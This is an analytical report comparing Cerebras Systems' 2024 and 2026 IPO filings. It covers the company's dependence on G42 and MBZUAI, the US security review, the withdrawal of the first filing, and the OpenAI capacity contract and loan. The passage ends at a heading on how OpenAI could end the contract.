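# How Cerebras's customers, business and disclosed risks changed between its 2024 and 2026 IPO filings

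## Cerebras and its two attempts to go public

Cerebras Systems, based in Sunnyvale, California, designs very large computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI), builds machines around them and rents out computing on those machines. Andrew Feldman, its chief executive, founded the company with four others in 2016. It raised $5.55 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since 14 May 2026.

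Cerebras first filed to go public in September 2024, when one customer, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, supplied 87% of its revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*. It withdrew that filing in October 2025 and published a new one in April 2026. Between the two filings, it signed a contract worth more than $20 billion with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and people close to the company began telling reporters that its customer base was broadening. Readers can check that claim by comparing the filings.

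### A chip the size of a wafer

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cut the disc into pieces. Cerebras makes one chip, called the Wafer-Scale Engine, out of the whole wafer. The third generation, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimetres and has 4 trillion transistors and 900,000 cores, the small units that do the calculating. In the prospectus for its 2026 offering, Cerebras says the chip is 58 times larger than the B200, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. That figure compares the WSE-3 with a single piece of silicon, but Nvidia sells the B200 as a package of two. Together the two pieces cover about 1,600 square millimetres, which makes the WSE-3 about 29 times larger than the package.

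The chip's size makes room for 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, which provides most of the design's speed. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the processor has to read the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025) explains that chips usually keep those numbers in external memory, and that moving data back and forth slows them down. The WSE-3 holds them in SRAM (static random-access memory), a fast kind of memory, on the same silicon as the cores. Cerebras told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a core can reach this memory within one clock cycle, the basic unit of time in a chip. According to the company's prospectus, data flows between memory and cores at 21 petabytes a second, 2,625 times the rate in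 a B200 package. The design therefore suits inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers, especially when someone is waiting for the result, such as help with writing code.

SRAM is more expensive than ordinary memory and takes up more space, and 44 gigabytes is small for a large model. At two bytes per parameter, it holds about 22 billion parameters, so a bigger model has to run across several linked machines. Cerebras advertises answers up to 15 times faster than those from leading GPU-based systems on open-source models. In announcing its April filing, Cerebras (2026) added that such comparisons come from outside benchmarks or its own tests, and that the advantage may vary with the workload, configuration and model.

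Inference became Cerebras's main selling point over time. The first machines went into production in August 2019, the next generation in April 2021 and the CS-3, which houses the WSE-3, in March 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*. The founders admit in their letter to investors that the early systems "struggled to find a home". In Cerebras' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft from June of that year, the company wrote that many customers had already trained models over 10 times faster than on comparable GPU systems, but that it only expected a tenfold advantage for inference. By 2026 fast inference led the sales pitch. In August 2026 the company unveiled a newer system, the CS-4, a rack built around three wafer-size processors, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

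Cerebras earns money from this technology in two ways. It sells machines to customers who want them on their own premises, often for data security or national control, and sometimes operates them for the buyer. It also rents out computing on machines it runs itself. Customers can pay by the token, hire capacity by the week or month, or reserve it for the long term, either directly from Cerebras or through other companies' cloud services. Hardware revenue jumps when a large order ships, while rental revenue comes in steadily. To offer rentals, Cerebras has to pay for machines and data centres before customers have paid to use them.

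### What a company files, and why its customers matter

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, using Form S-1. The form sets out the company's business, its accounts and the risks of buying the shares. The version given to buyers is called the prospectus. The company cannot sell the shares until the registration becomes effective.

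A company going public may begin by submitting a confidential draft of its filing. SEC staff review the draft and the company revises it, but the public can't see it until the company files openly, which it must do before it starts marketing the shares widely. Cerebras's June 2024 draft left the price, the number of shares and the stock exchange blank, and omitted the accounts for the first quarter of that year. By 29 August the company was on its third version, according to the cover of the Cerebras (2024) draft on the SEC's website.

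Customer concentration, the degree to which revenue comes from a few buyers, is one of the first things investors look for in an S-1. If one buyer accounts for most of a supplier's revenue, it can undo years of growth by stopping its orders, and it can use that threat to negotiate lower prices. The buyer's own problems can also hurt the supplier, such as a shortage of money or, as with G42, scrutiny from a foreign government's security officials.

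On the day the shares began trading, Feldman said public investors understand that companies like Cerebras and Nvidia tend to have a few very large customers, because those customers are the ones ahead in AI (Nolan and Goldman, 2026, *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double*). He has a point about who buys AI computing, but Cerebras's customers can always turn to Nvidia, whose own customers have limited alternatives.

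### The filing of September 2024

Private investors had valued Cerebras at $4 billion in 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Confidentially for US IPO* (2024). The company submitted its first confidential draft filing on 17 June 2024, disclosed the submission on 31 July, and filed publicly on 30 September. It hoped to raise $750 million to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $8 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia rival Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2024).

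Cerebras did not complete the offering it filed for in 2024. It never set a price or updated the prospectus, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). A US national security review of a $335 million investment by G42 had delayed the offering, according to Srivastava's Reuters report *AI chip firm Cerebras Systems files to withdraw US IPO* (2025). On 30 September 2025, exactly a year after the public filing, Cerebras announced that private investors led by the fund managers Fidelity and Atreides had invested $1.1 billion at a valuation of $8.1 billion. On 3 October it asked the SEC to withdraw the registration.

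Cerebras submitted a confidential draft of its first IPO filing in June 2024, made the filing public on 30 September 2024, and withdrew it in October 2025. Later accounts have confused these dates, and some readers think the filing dates from October.

### Why Cerebras withdrew

In its withdrawal request to the SEC, Cerebras said only that it did not intend to carry out the offering "at this time". Feldman later admitted that saying no more had been a mistake. In a fuller statement printed by SiliconANGLE, the company said that its S-1 "had become stale", that it had had record revenue in 2024 and expected another record in 2025, and that its inference business was growing exponentially. It called the withdrawal an administrative step that would not change the timing of the IPO. In a LinkedIn post quoted in a CNBC article that Newsio republished, Feldman wrote that the company would file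 again with new accounts and an updated strategy. Cerebras had already described selling "on premise and via the cloud" in its June 2024 draft, although CNBC presented the cloud business as an addition made in 2025. The cloud business had grown by then.

Journalists offered other explanations. Nolan and Goldman linked both the delay and the withdrawal to scrutiny of G42 and of the company's dependence on it. A Fortune newsletter the next day (2026) said the chief executive's past conviction had also worried investors in 2024. SiliconANGLE thought the new private money had probably played a part, although Bloomberg's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) reported that Feldman had said when the round closed that it would not affect the plan to list. Srivastava's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Withdraws US IPO Plans After $1.1 Billion Funding Round* (2025) reported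 that analysts considered the withdrawal a strategic choice and saw no sign of a weak market for new shares.

The company's explanation is true but incomplete. The financial statements in the old S-1 ended in June 2024, too early to support a share sale in October 2025, but a company can update an S-1 by amending it, so age alone does not explain the withdrawal. The private round probably explains more. It raised more than the top of the range that Cerebras had reportedly hoped for from the IPO, at about the same valuation, so the company no longer needed to hurry. Withdrawing also delayed disclosure, whether or not Cerebras intended it. An amendment to the 2024 filing would have been public immediately, with new figures for each large customer. Cerebras instead submitted the replacement as a confidential draft on 22 December 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras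 Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026), and it stayed confidential for almost four months.

### The reports of early 2026

During those months investors had to rely on the press. Bloomberg reported in February that Cerebras had raised about $1 billion more at a valuation of $23 billion, nearly three times its valuation the previous autumn. AMD, a rival chipmaker, was among the investors. On 23 February, according to Newsquawk's *US AI company Cerebras reportedly confidentially files for a US IPO* (2026), the technology news site The Information reported that the company had filed confidentially.

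The claim about customers comes from Mergermarket, a news service on company deals. ION Analytics' *Cerebras works toward 2Q IPO launch as business scaled significantly* cites four people familiar with the plans. Two of them said that Cerebras "has been diversifying its customer base" and that recent business had broadened its commercial footprint. The article is undated but appears to date from about the middle of February 2026, because the $23 billion round was complete and one source described the IPO market as entering a lull "in mid-February" that would last into March.

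This is weak evidence, because the article doesn't give the sources' roles, and people close to a planned share sale often gain from its success. The article names only OpenAI as a customer and gives no customer's share of revenue. Cerebras declined to comment. The article mentions that investors had "previously" worried about customer concentration, which could make the worry seem out of date, but it doesn't report any source saying that the company's risks had changed.

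Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Said to Tap Morgan Stanley for IPO Return* (2026), published on 6 March, also cites unnamed people. It reports that Cerebras had picked Morgan Stanley to lead an offering of about $2 billion, possibly in April, and had filed new paperwork. The longer text in The Star's *AI chipmaker Cerebras taps Morgan Stanley for IPO return* (2026) adds that Citigroup and Barclays, which had led the 2024 attempt, were still involved, and that OpenAI had released its first model running on Cerebras chips in February. Neither report mentions a wider range of customers. The new paperwork was still confidential, so in March no reader outside the process could check what Mergermarket's sources had said.

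### The public filing and the share sale

Cerebras published its new S-1 on 17 April 2026. On 4 May it offered 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each (Cerebras, 2026), which would have raised at most $3.5 billion. Demand led the company to raise both the number of shares and the price. The range of $150 to $160 that *Cerebras Shares Soar in Chip IPO* (Jander, 2026) gives as the initial one was already an increase. On 13 May Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185, for $5.55 billion before the underwriting banks' fees of $130 million. The banks also had the right to buy another 4.5 million shares. Buyers got little say in the company because their Class A shares carry one vote each, while the Class B shares carry 20 and were to hold about 99.2% of all votes after the sale.

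The April filing also gave the figures that had been missing in February and March. G42's share of revenue had fallen to 24% in 2025, but another customer in the United Arab Emirates, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), supplied 62%, as Nolan and Goldman report. Together they supplied 86%, compared with 87% from G42 alone in the 2024 filing. Cerebras had not yet recognised any revenue from the $20 billion OpenAI contract. The diversification that Mergermarket's sources described had hardly begun to show in 2025 revenue, though they may have been thinking of signed contracts, which gave their claim some support. Three days after the filing, TechCentral.ie (2026) still credited the year's growth partly to "a diversified customer base".

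## G42, the customer behind the 2024 filing

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is an artificial intelligence (AI) group based in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). It develops AI models and owns cloud computing services, and Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in it. Its work with Cerebras began with language models for Arabic speakers. Cerebras reports in the *Business* section of its 2024 S-1 that G42 cut the training time of a 13-billion-parameter Arabic model from 68 days on a GPU cluster to four days on Cerebras machines. G42 later trained a 30-billion-parameter Arabic-English model, which Microsoft offers through its Azure cloud.

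### G42's share of the business

Before G42 began buying in bulk, Cerebras had a few small customers. Its 2022 revenue was $24.6 million, and the three largest customers supplied 17%, 15% and 13% of it, according to the accounting notes in the S-1. G42 supplied 83% of revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024, as Cerebras disclosed under *Risk Factors*. G42's purchases in those six months came to $119.1 million, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*.

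G42's share of hardware sales was even higher, at 95% in 2023 and 97% in the first half of 2024, according to Daloopa, a financial data company. All other customers together therefore bought only about $3 million of hardware in those six months and spent most of their $17 million on services.

The table below extends these figures to 2025, using the annual revenue totals in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). The dollar amounts for G42 and other customers are their percentages multiplied by total revenue, rounded to the nearest million.

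| Period | Total revenue | G42's share | Revenue from G42 | Revenue from all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6 million | 17% at most | $4 million at most | $20 million at least |
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 83% | $65 million | $13 million |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | 87% | $119 million | $17 million |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 85% | $247 million | $44 million |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 24% | $122 million | $388 million |

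Total revenue more than tripled in 2023, but revenue from customers other than G42 fell by at least a third. Hardware orders are irregular, so one weak year doesn't prove much. Still, the September 2024 S-1 gave investors little evidence of growth in 2023 from customers other than G42.

### From small investor to main source of cash

G42 invested in Cerebras before it became a large customer. In 2021 one of its affiliates paid $40 million for 1% of the company, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service. That price matches the $4 billion valuation of Cerebras's funding round that year.

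The large orders came in 2023. That September, the two companies signed a framework agreement that set general terms for later orders. Under the first order, which Cerebras attached to the S-1 as its *Purchase Order*, a G42 subsidiary in Delaware bought a cluster of CS-2 machines, the generation before the CS-3, along with installation, software updates and a warranty. Cerebras redacted the prices and quantities but not the payment structure. It could invoice for some of the machines as soon as the order took effect, before delivering any, and for later batches once G42 had accepted them.

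After delivery, G42 paid Cerebras to operate the machines under a separate statement of work, which Cerebras also filed. The machines went into data centres in the United States, so they needed no export licence. According to its *Prospectus Summary*, Cerebras also sold computing to other customers through the Condor Galaxy Cloud, which G42 owns.

In May 2024, G42 committed to buying $1.43 billion of Cerebras products by March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses*. That was 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue. At the end of 2023, Cerebras had a total of $19.2 million in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned.

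Cerebras said under *Risk Factors* that certain customers advanced funds with their orders. It had to hold this money in trust and spend it only on what the order specified, such as components. In some circumstances, a customer could demand any unspent money back or take ownership of components bought with the advance. Cerebras warned that it might not have enough cash for such a refund.

Cerebras did not name these customers in the warning, but its accounts suggest that they included G42. In the first half of 2024, its operations generated net cash of $311.8 million despite a net loss of $66.6 million. In the first half of 2023, they had used $70.2 million. Advance payments most likely explain a swing of that size, and no other customer was buying on a similar scale. At the end of June 2024, Cerebras held only $90.9 million in cash and cash equivalents, so a large refund would have been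 hard to pay.

These advance payments made G42 a funder as well as a customer. Cerebras designs its chips but relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, and it has to order wafers long before it can deliver a machine. A young company would normally raise money from investors or lenders to cover its costs in the meantime. G42's payments covered part of those costs without Cerebras having to sell shares first.

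### What the discount did to profit margins

Cerebras gave G42 a volume discount. Sacra's *Cerebras Margins Compressed by G42 Discount* links the discount to a fall in Cerebras's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of what a company sells. The margin was 50.5% in the first half of 2023 and 41.1% in the first half of 2024.

As Sacra acknowledges, the discount only partly explains the lower margin, because the mix of sales had also changed. Services supplied 82% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2023, when it sold very little hardware, and 24% a year later. Services had the higher margin in both periods, so the shift towards hardware would have lowered the overall margin even if Cerebras had charged G42 full price.

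According to the accounts in the *Prospectus Summary*, Cerebras lost money on hardware in the first half of 2023, when its costs were $2.0 million against sales of $1.6 million. A year later it kept about 36% of hardware revenue after direct costs, despite the discount. The margin on services fell from about 68% to 57%. If services had still made up 82% of revenue, the 2024 margins on hardware and services would have produced an overall margin of about 53%, slightly higher than the year before. The move into hardware therefore accounts for all of the reported decline.

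The 50.5% gross margin is also a weak starting point for comparison, because it comes from the first half of 2023, when sales totalled only $8.7 million. The margin for all of 2023 was 33.5%, so the 41.1% of early 2024 was an improvement on the previous year. The discount reduced what Cerebras earned on each machine, but the fall from 50.5% is a poor measure of how much.

### The plan to buy shares

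G42 also agreed to buy 22,851,296 new Cerebras shares by 15 April 2025 for $335 million, or about $14.66 a share. Existing investors and staff held about 130 million shares at the time, including preferred shares that would convert into ordinary ones but excluding employee stock options. At G42's price, those shares were worth about $1.9 billion, less than half of the 2021 valuation and about a quarter of the $7 billion to $8 billion valuation that Cerebras reportedly wanted in the IPO.

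The low price amounted to a second discount. If the IPO had gone ahead at the hoped-for valuation, G42's new shares would have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars more than it was due to pay for them. They would also have left G42 owning about 15% of the company, before counting employee options and the shares sold in the IPO.

G42 could also buy more shares if it placed more large orders, under a clause Cerebras called the G42 Option. EnterpriseAM puts the discount on those shares at 17.5%. The orders that raised Cerebras's revenue could therefore also have increased G42's stake in the company.

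Argaam, a Saudi financial news site, saw a conflict of interest in this arrangement. As a shareholder, G42 would gain if Cerebras became more valuable, but as a customer it would want to pay as little as possible. Investors could not tell which motive had shaped the price of any single sale. The concern is reasonable, because a customer that can buy many shares cheaply may order more machines than it otherwise would. Revenue from such orders is weaker evidence of demand than revenue from a customer with no stake.

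### Why the purchase led to a security review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that examines foreign investments for risks to national security. It can review deals that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. If the business works with sensitive technology, the committee can also review smaller stakes that come with a board seat, access to technical information or a say in decisions. The president can block a deal. Notifying the committee is often voluntary, but companies do it because the government is unlikely to undo a deal that the committee has cleared.

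Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified the committee while G42 still planned to buy voting shares, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami. The deal would have given a foreign group a large voting stake in a designer of advanced AI chips. EnterpriseAM reported that the committee was also weighing G42's past links with Huawei, the Chinese technology company, even though G42 had signed an agreement with the US government to cut those links and sell its Chinese investments. In 2024 Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, welcomed G42's decision to "reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies".

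The companies then changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares. Cerebras probably created this class of shares in September 2024, just before publishing its S-1. It had offered "common stock", with no class specified, on the cover of the draft it submitted confidentially on 29 August. In the public version of 30 September, it offered Class A shares with one vote each and described a separate non-voting Class N reserved for G42.

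Cerebras and G42 asked to withdraw their notice, arguing that an investor without votes would have no influence over the company and that the purchase therefore fell outside the committee's powers. But each Class N share could convert into a voting Class A share, which weakened the argument. Removing the votes also left G42 with the influence it already had as the source of 87% of revenue.

Cerebras treated the matter as unsettled in the S-1. It told investors that if the committee claimed jurisdiction and the government stopped the purchase, Cerebras and G42 had agreed to look for another arrangement that would give G42 the same economic benefit as owning the shares. They had not discussed what form this might take. Cerebras might therefore have owed G42 the value of the shares even if the government had blocked the purchase.

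### How the review ended

The review continued after the change to non-voting shares. According to TensorFeed, a technology site, the committee was still considering the request to withdraw the notice when Cerebras published the S-1. On 8 October 2024 Seeking Alpha's *Nvidia competitor Cerebras may postpone IPO amid national security review* (2024) summarised a Reuters report that Cerebras would probably cancel the investor meetings planned for the following week. The company still expected approval before the end of the year.

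On 31 March 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The deadline for G42's share purchase was two weeks later.

Cerebras had argued that the deal needed no review, but the committee was free to disagree with that legal argument or to take its time, so a formal clearance was still possible. The committee had received a notice, and the companies could not end the case simply by asking to withdraw. The case stayed open all winter, until the announcement of March 2025 closed it. TensorFeed overlooked this announcement when it later claimed that the companies got round the security question without resolving it.

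The exact outcome is less clear than the headlines suggested, because the committee keeps its cases confidential and the public has only Cerebras's description. "All open issues" could mean that the committee approved the purchase, perhaps with conditions, or that it agreed it had no authority over the revised deal. Either would have removed the obstacle to the IPO.

The review explains the delay in late 2024 and early 2025, but not why Cerebras withdrew its S-1 in October 2025, six months after announcing the clearance.

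### Smaller orders and new warrants

G42 kept buying through the rest of 2024. The Next Platform had predicted a very good second half for Cerebras if G42 bought as much as it seemed inclined to. Cerebras's revenue for those six months was about $154 million. G42 accounted for about $128 million of that, slightly more than it had in the first half.

Revenue from G42 fell by half in 2025, from about $247 million to $122 million. G42's share of total revenue fell more steeply, from 85% to 24%, because revenue from other customers grew. Even if G42 had spent as much as in 2024, its share would have fallen to about 39%.

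Cerebras's revenue from G42 in 2024 and 2025 totalled about $369 million, roughly a quarter of the $1.43 billion commitment even if all of it counted towards that commitment. G42 may have paid for more than the revenue reflects, because Cerebras records hardware revenue only when it delivers the machines or the customer accepts them. Some of the orders may also have passed to MBZUAI, which has close ties to G42. Even so, investors who treated the commitment as a forecast of the following year's revenue from G42 would have greatly overestimated it.

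Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (22 December 2025) reported that Cerebras no longer listed G42 among its investors. Cerebras also recorded an accounting gain in 2025 on the agreement for G42's $335 million share purchase, which suggests that the two companies had ended or replaced that agreement.

In the same month, Cerebras issued G42 a warrant giving it the right to buy 1,857,516 shares at a set price close to zero. In April 2026 it issued another on similar terms for 1,655,975 shares. Semafor's report and the December warrant can both be accurate, since a warrant holder does not own the shares until it uses the warrant to buy them.

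Cerebras may have given G42 the nearly free warrants to compensate it for giving up its purchase of Cerebras shares, whatever the reason the purchase fell through. In the 2024 agreement, Cerebras had promised to look for an equivalent benefit if the government prevented G42 from buying the shares. Cerebras may also, or instead, have wanted to encourage new orders, since it gave warrants to other large customers too.

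Either way, G42's warrants covered shares worth about $650 million at the $185 IPO price that Cerebras set in May 2026. That was more than Cerebras's total revenue from G42 for 2023 through 2025, which was about $435 million. This comparison doesn't measure profit or loss, because the share price had risen greatly and the warrants may have replaced rights that G42 already held.

### A dangerous dependency or a launch customer

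Argaam warned that Cerebras's revenue would collapse if G42 cancelled its purchases. It also objected that Cerebras expected to depend less on a few customers but offered no firm plan for doing so. Cerebras's own warnings in the S-1 support much of this argument. The company acknowledged that G42 might need less computing or turn to competitors, and that a change in the laws affecting G42 could harm the business. The advances added a financial risk, because if the two companies fell out, Cerebras could have lost its largest source of revenue and faced a demand for refunds at the same time.

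Sacra offers the more favourable reading. A company that builds expensive machines needs large early orders to plan its manufacturing, and the first big buyer often gets special prices because it takes the risk of an unproven product. This describes Cerebras in 2023 fairly well. Its other customers were spending less than they had the year before, and it had no long-term supply agreement with TSMC. G42 gave it orders large enough to justify volume production, some of the cash to pay for it, and experience running large clusters for someone else.

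The results for 2025 support parts of both arguments. G42 cut its spending sharply, as the critics had feared, within a year of the public filing, but Cerebras's total revenue still rose by 76%. Cerebras could absorb the loss mainly because MBZUAI bought even more than G42 had the year before, so the growth doesn't show that Cerebras could manage without customers in Abu Dhabi.

On balance, the launch-customer account better explains why Cerebras accepted the deal. The company had few other ways to grow so fast, and it still made a profit on each discounted machine before research and overheads. Giving G42 shares hurt Cerebras more than the discount did. Promising G42 a large stake at a low price led to the security review that delayed Cerebras's first IPO, and the company was still issuing stock rights to G42 a month before the second.

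## OpenAI: the 750-megawatt contract and the model run on Cerebras chips

Two customers in Abu Dhabi, MBZUAI and G42, supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. The company's best evidence that it would depend less on them was a contract with OpenAI, the Master Relationship Agreement. OpenAI agreed to pay more than $20 billion, nearly 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue, for 750 megawatts of computing capacity for inference. AI companies measure capacity by the electric power that the installed machines can draw. OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion and received a warrant that could make it the company's largest shareholder.

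OpenAI and Cerebras signed the contract in December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026, before the public had used any of OpenAI's own products on Cerebras chips. OpenAI released the first such product, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on 12 February.

### From a demonstration to a contract

Some OpenAI models ran on Cerebras machines before the contract. Feldman told The American Bazaar, a news site, that talks began in August 2025, after Cerebras had demonstrated that OpenAI's open-source models ran more efficiently on its chips than on GPUs. These were probably the gpt-oss models, which The Gentle Light's *Cerebras signs OpenAI deal worth over $10 billion ahead of IPO* lists as running on Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD hardware. Anyone can download and run the parameters of these open-weight models, so Cerebras didn't need OpenAI as a customer to give its demonstration. Feldman was promoting his own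 product, though, and "more efficiently" could refer to speed, cost or power.

OpenAI and Cerebras were already negotiating when Cerebras withdrew its first S-1 in October 2025, which suggests another reason for the withdrawal. An updated filing that autumn would still have shown a company dependent on Abu Dhabi, while a filing after the OpenAI deal could show billions of dollars in contracted sales to an American customer.

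OpenAI and Cerebras probably signed the contract around 24 December 2025, because the warrant Cerebras issued in connection with it was set to expire by 24 December 2035, which would fit a ten-year term. Cerebras had submitted its new draft S-1 to the SEC on 22 December. The promissory note for the loan followed on 5 January 2026, according to BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc*, a list of the contracts in the company's filings.

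In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the purchase as 750 megawatts of "ultra low-latency" computing, arriving in stages through 2028. Latency is the delay between a request and its answer. Sachin Katti of OpenAI said the company wanted a portfolio of computing systems, each matched to the work it did best, with Cerebras as the fast option for inference. The announcement left out the price, the loan and the warrant, all of which Cerebras disclosed in the S-1 it published in April.

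### What Codex-Spark showed

Codex is OpenAI's tool for writing software. By 2026, OpenAI's most capable models could work on a programming task for hours or days without help. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a smaller model for programmers who want to watch the model work and interrupt or redirect it partway through. By default, it makes small edits and doesn't run tests unless asked.

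OpenAI reported that Codex-Spark generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. At that rate, it writes a 2,000-token change in about two seconds. Codex-Spark was the first model that OpenAI itself offered to its customers on Cerebras chips. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts First Model Using Chips From Nvidia Rival Cerebras* (2026) calls it OpenAI's first model to run on those chips, but gpt-oss had already run on them.

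Users gave up some accuracy for the speed. Codex-Spark scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of software engineering tasks, while the full GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. The gap mainly reflects OpenAI's choice of a smaller model, since changing the chip makes little difference to a model's answers. The chip may have influenced that choice, because a small model fits more easily into the Wafer-Scale Engine's 44 gigabytes of memory.

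The speed also had causes other than Cerebras's chips, so the 1,000 tokens per second doesn't measure Cerebras's advantage over Nvidia. A smaller model runs faster on any chip, and OpenAI did not report how fast Codex-Spark would run on GPUs. While developing the model, OpenAI also rewrote parts of its own software, which halved the wait for the first token and cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and OpenAI's servers by 80%. OpenAI planned to use these changes for all its models, including those on GPUs.

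The launch did show that Cerebras machines could work inside the system OpenAI uses to serve its customers. OpenAI connected them to the same serving software as the rest of its computers. This mattered commercially because a fast chip is of little use to OpenAI if engineers have to build a separate service around it.

Codex-Spark was weaker evidence that Cerebras could supply computing on the scale of the contract. OpenAI released the model as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers and let a small group of companies use it in their own software. It set separate usage limits for the model and warned that users might have to queue when demand was high. OpenAI started small partly to give Cerebras time to add data-centre capacity. It had not yet put its larger models on Cerebras chips.

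OpenAI also wrote that GPUs "remain foundational" and produce the most cost-effective tokens for broad use, so it did not present Cerebras as a replacement for Nvidia. In other words, OpenAI was buying speed for work where delays matter, and it expected to do most of its computing elsewhere. Cerebras can build a large business on that demand, but only if users value fast answers enough to cover the higher cost.

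### What OpenAI agreed to buy

Cerebras has to install the 750 megawatts in batches, called tranches, between 2026 and 2028. Each tranche has a term of three or four years, which OpenAI can extend to a total of five, according to the prospectus. A tranche that enters service at the end of 2028 could therefore bring in revenue until the end of 2033.

OpenAI can also buy another 1.25 gigawatts of capacity for installation by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. OpenAI alone decides whether to buy it, so Cerebras can't count on the revenue.

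The 750 megawatts are a firmer commitment because OpenAI has agreed to take-or-pay terms, under which a customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, an analysis by the technology research firm Futurum Group, suggests that demand for AI coding tools may justify the whole contracted capacity. OpenAI owes Cerebras for delivered capacity regardless of that demand, so the demand matters more for the optional 1.25 gigawatts.

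OpenAI pays its fees as Cerebras delivers each tranche, so Cerebras has to find sites, build machines and install them before it can charge for their use. OpenAI also reimburses certain data-centre costs, known as pass-through costs, so it bears any increase in them. Cerebras counts the reimbursements as revenue under standard accounting rules but leaves them out of core revenue, its own adjusted measure.

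Dividing $20 billion by 750 megawatts gives an average price of about $27 million per megawatt. OpenAI would pay about $6.7 million per megawatt each year if every tranche ran for four years, or about $8.9 million if every tranche ran for three. With all 750 megawatts in service, Cerebras would receive between $5 billion and $6.7 billion a year, about 10 to 13 times its total revenue in 2025.

These figures are rough because Cerebras gives the contract's value only as "more than" $20 billion, and the price may differ between tranches. Megawatts measure electrical power rather than computing, so a price per megawatt can't show whether Cerebras charges more for the same work than a company renting out Nvidia machines.

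The contract left Cerebras free to sell to at least some of OpenAI's competitors. Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026), an SEC filing that contains its quarterly results, reports that it signed capacity agreements with Cognition and Lovable in the second quarter of 2026. Both companies sell AI coding products that compete with OpenAI's Codex. However, Cerebras blacked out passages in several of the contracts on BamSEC's list, so outsiders can't rule out restrictions on sales to particular rivals.

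### Why the reported value doubled

In January, the press valued OpenAI's deal with Cerebras at over $10 billion. By the time of the IPO, the figure was over $20 billion, though the committed capacity was still 750 megawatts.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that people familiar with the matter put the deal at "more than $10 billion". Cerebras's management gave a higher figure, more than $20 billion, on its first earnings call as a public company, according to MarketBeat (2026), a stock market news site.

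The higher figure probably doesn't include the optional 1.25 gigawatts, because Cerebras's backlog is too large. At the end of June 2026, Cerebras had $25.4 billion in remaining performance obligations, which is contracted revenue it had not yet earned. A company can't include an option in that total until the customer exercises it. If OpenAI's firm commitment were worth only about $10 billion, other customers would have to account for about $15 billion, roughly 30 times what all customers spent with Cerebras in 2025.

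The most likely explanation is that Bloomberg's sources gave a cautious minimum, since "more than $10 billion" is also true of a contract worth more than $20 billion. They may have been thinking of an earlier stage of the talks, or left out some payments, such as the reimbursed data-centre costs. In any of these cases, the change from $10 billion to $20 billion is not evidence that OpenAI's demand grew after it tried the chips.

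### A loan that Cerebras can repay in computing

OpenAI advanced the loan in January 2026 so that Cerebras could speed up its engineering, manufacturing and data-centre expansion. Cerebras had $702 million in cash and cash equivalents at the end of 2025, but it needed more because it had just promised to install far more capacity than it had ever built.

The loan's interest rate is 6% a year, or about $60 million annually on the full amount. Cerebras must repay it in equal instalments over three years, starting after it delivers the last part of the first 250 megawatts. The final deadline is 31 December 2032, and Cerebras can repay early without penalty.

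Cerebras can also repay the loan with computing capacity, hardware or other services, and OpenAI waives the interest on any part repaid this way. At the contract's average price, $1 billion buys about 37 megawatts for a full term, or 5% of the committed capacity. If Cerebras repaid with that capacity, it would earn revenue but receive no new cash, because it would already have spent the money on building it.

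Like G42's advance payments, OpenAI's loan helped pay for machines the customer wanted. The loan has a clearer repayment schedule than those payments but gives the customer more control. OpenAI has a security interest (a claim on assets if Cerebras fails to pay) and can, in some circumstances, take control of the bank account that holds the loan money.

Cerebras recorded the loan at $918 million at the end of June 2026. It classified $736 million of that as due within a year, much more than equal instalments over three years would require. It may have planned to settle a large part early with computing or hardware. It had listed no cash repayments by then.

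### How OpenAI could end the contract

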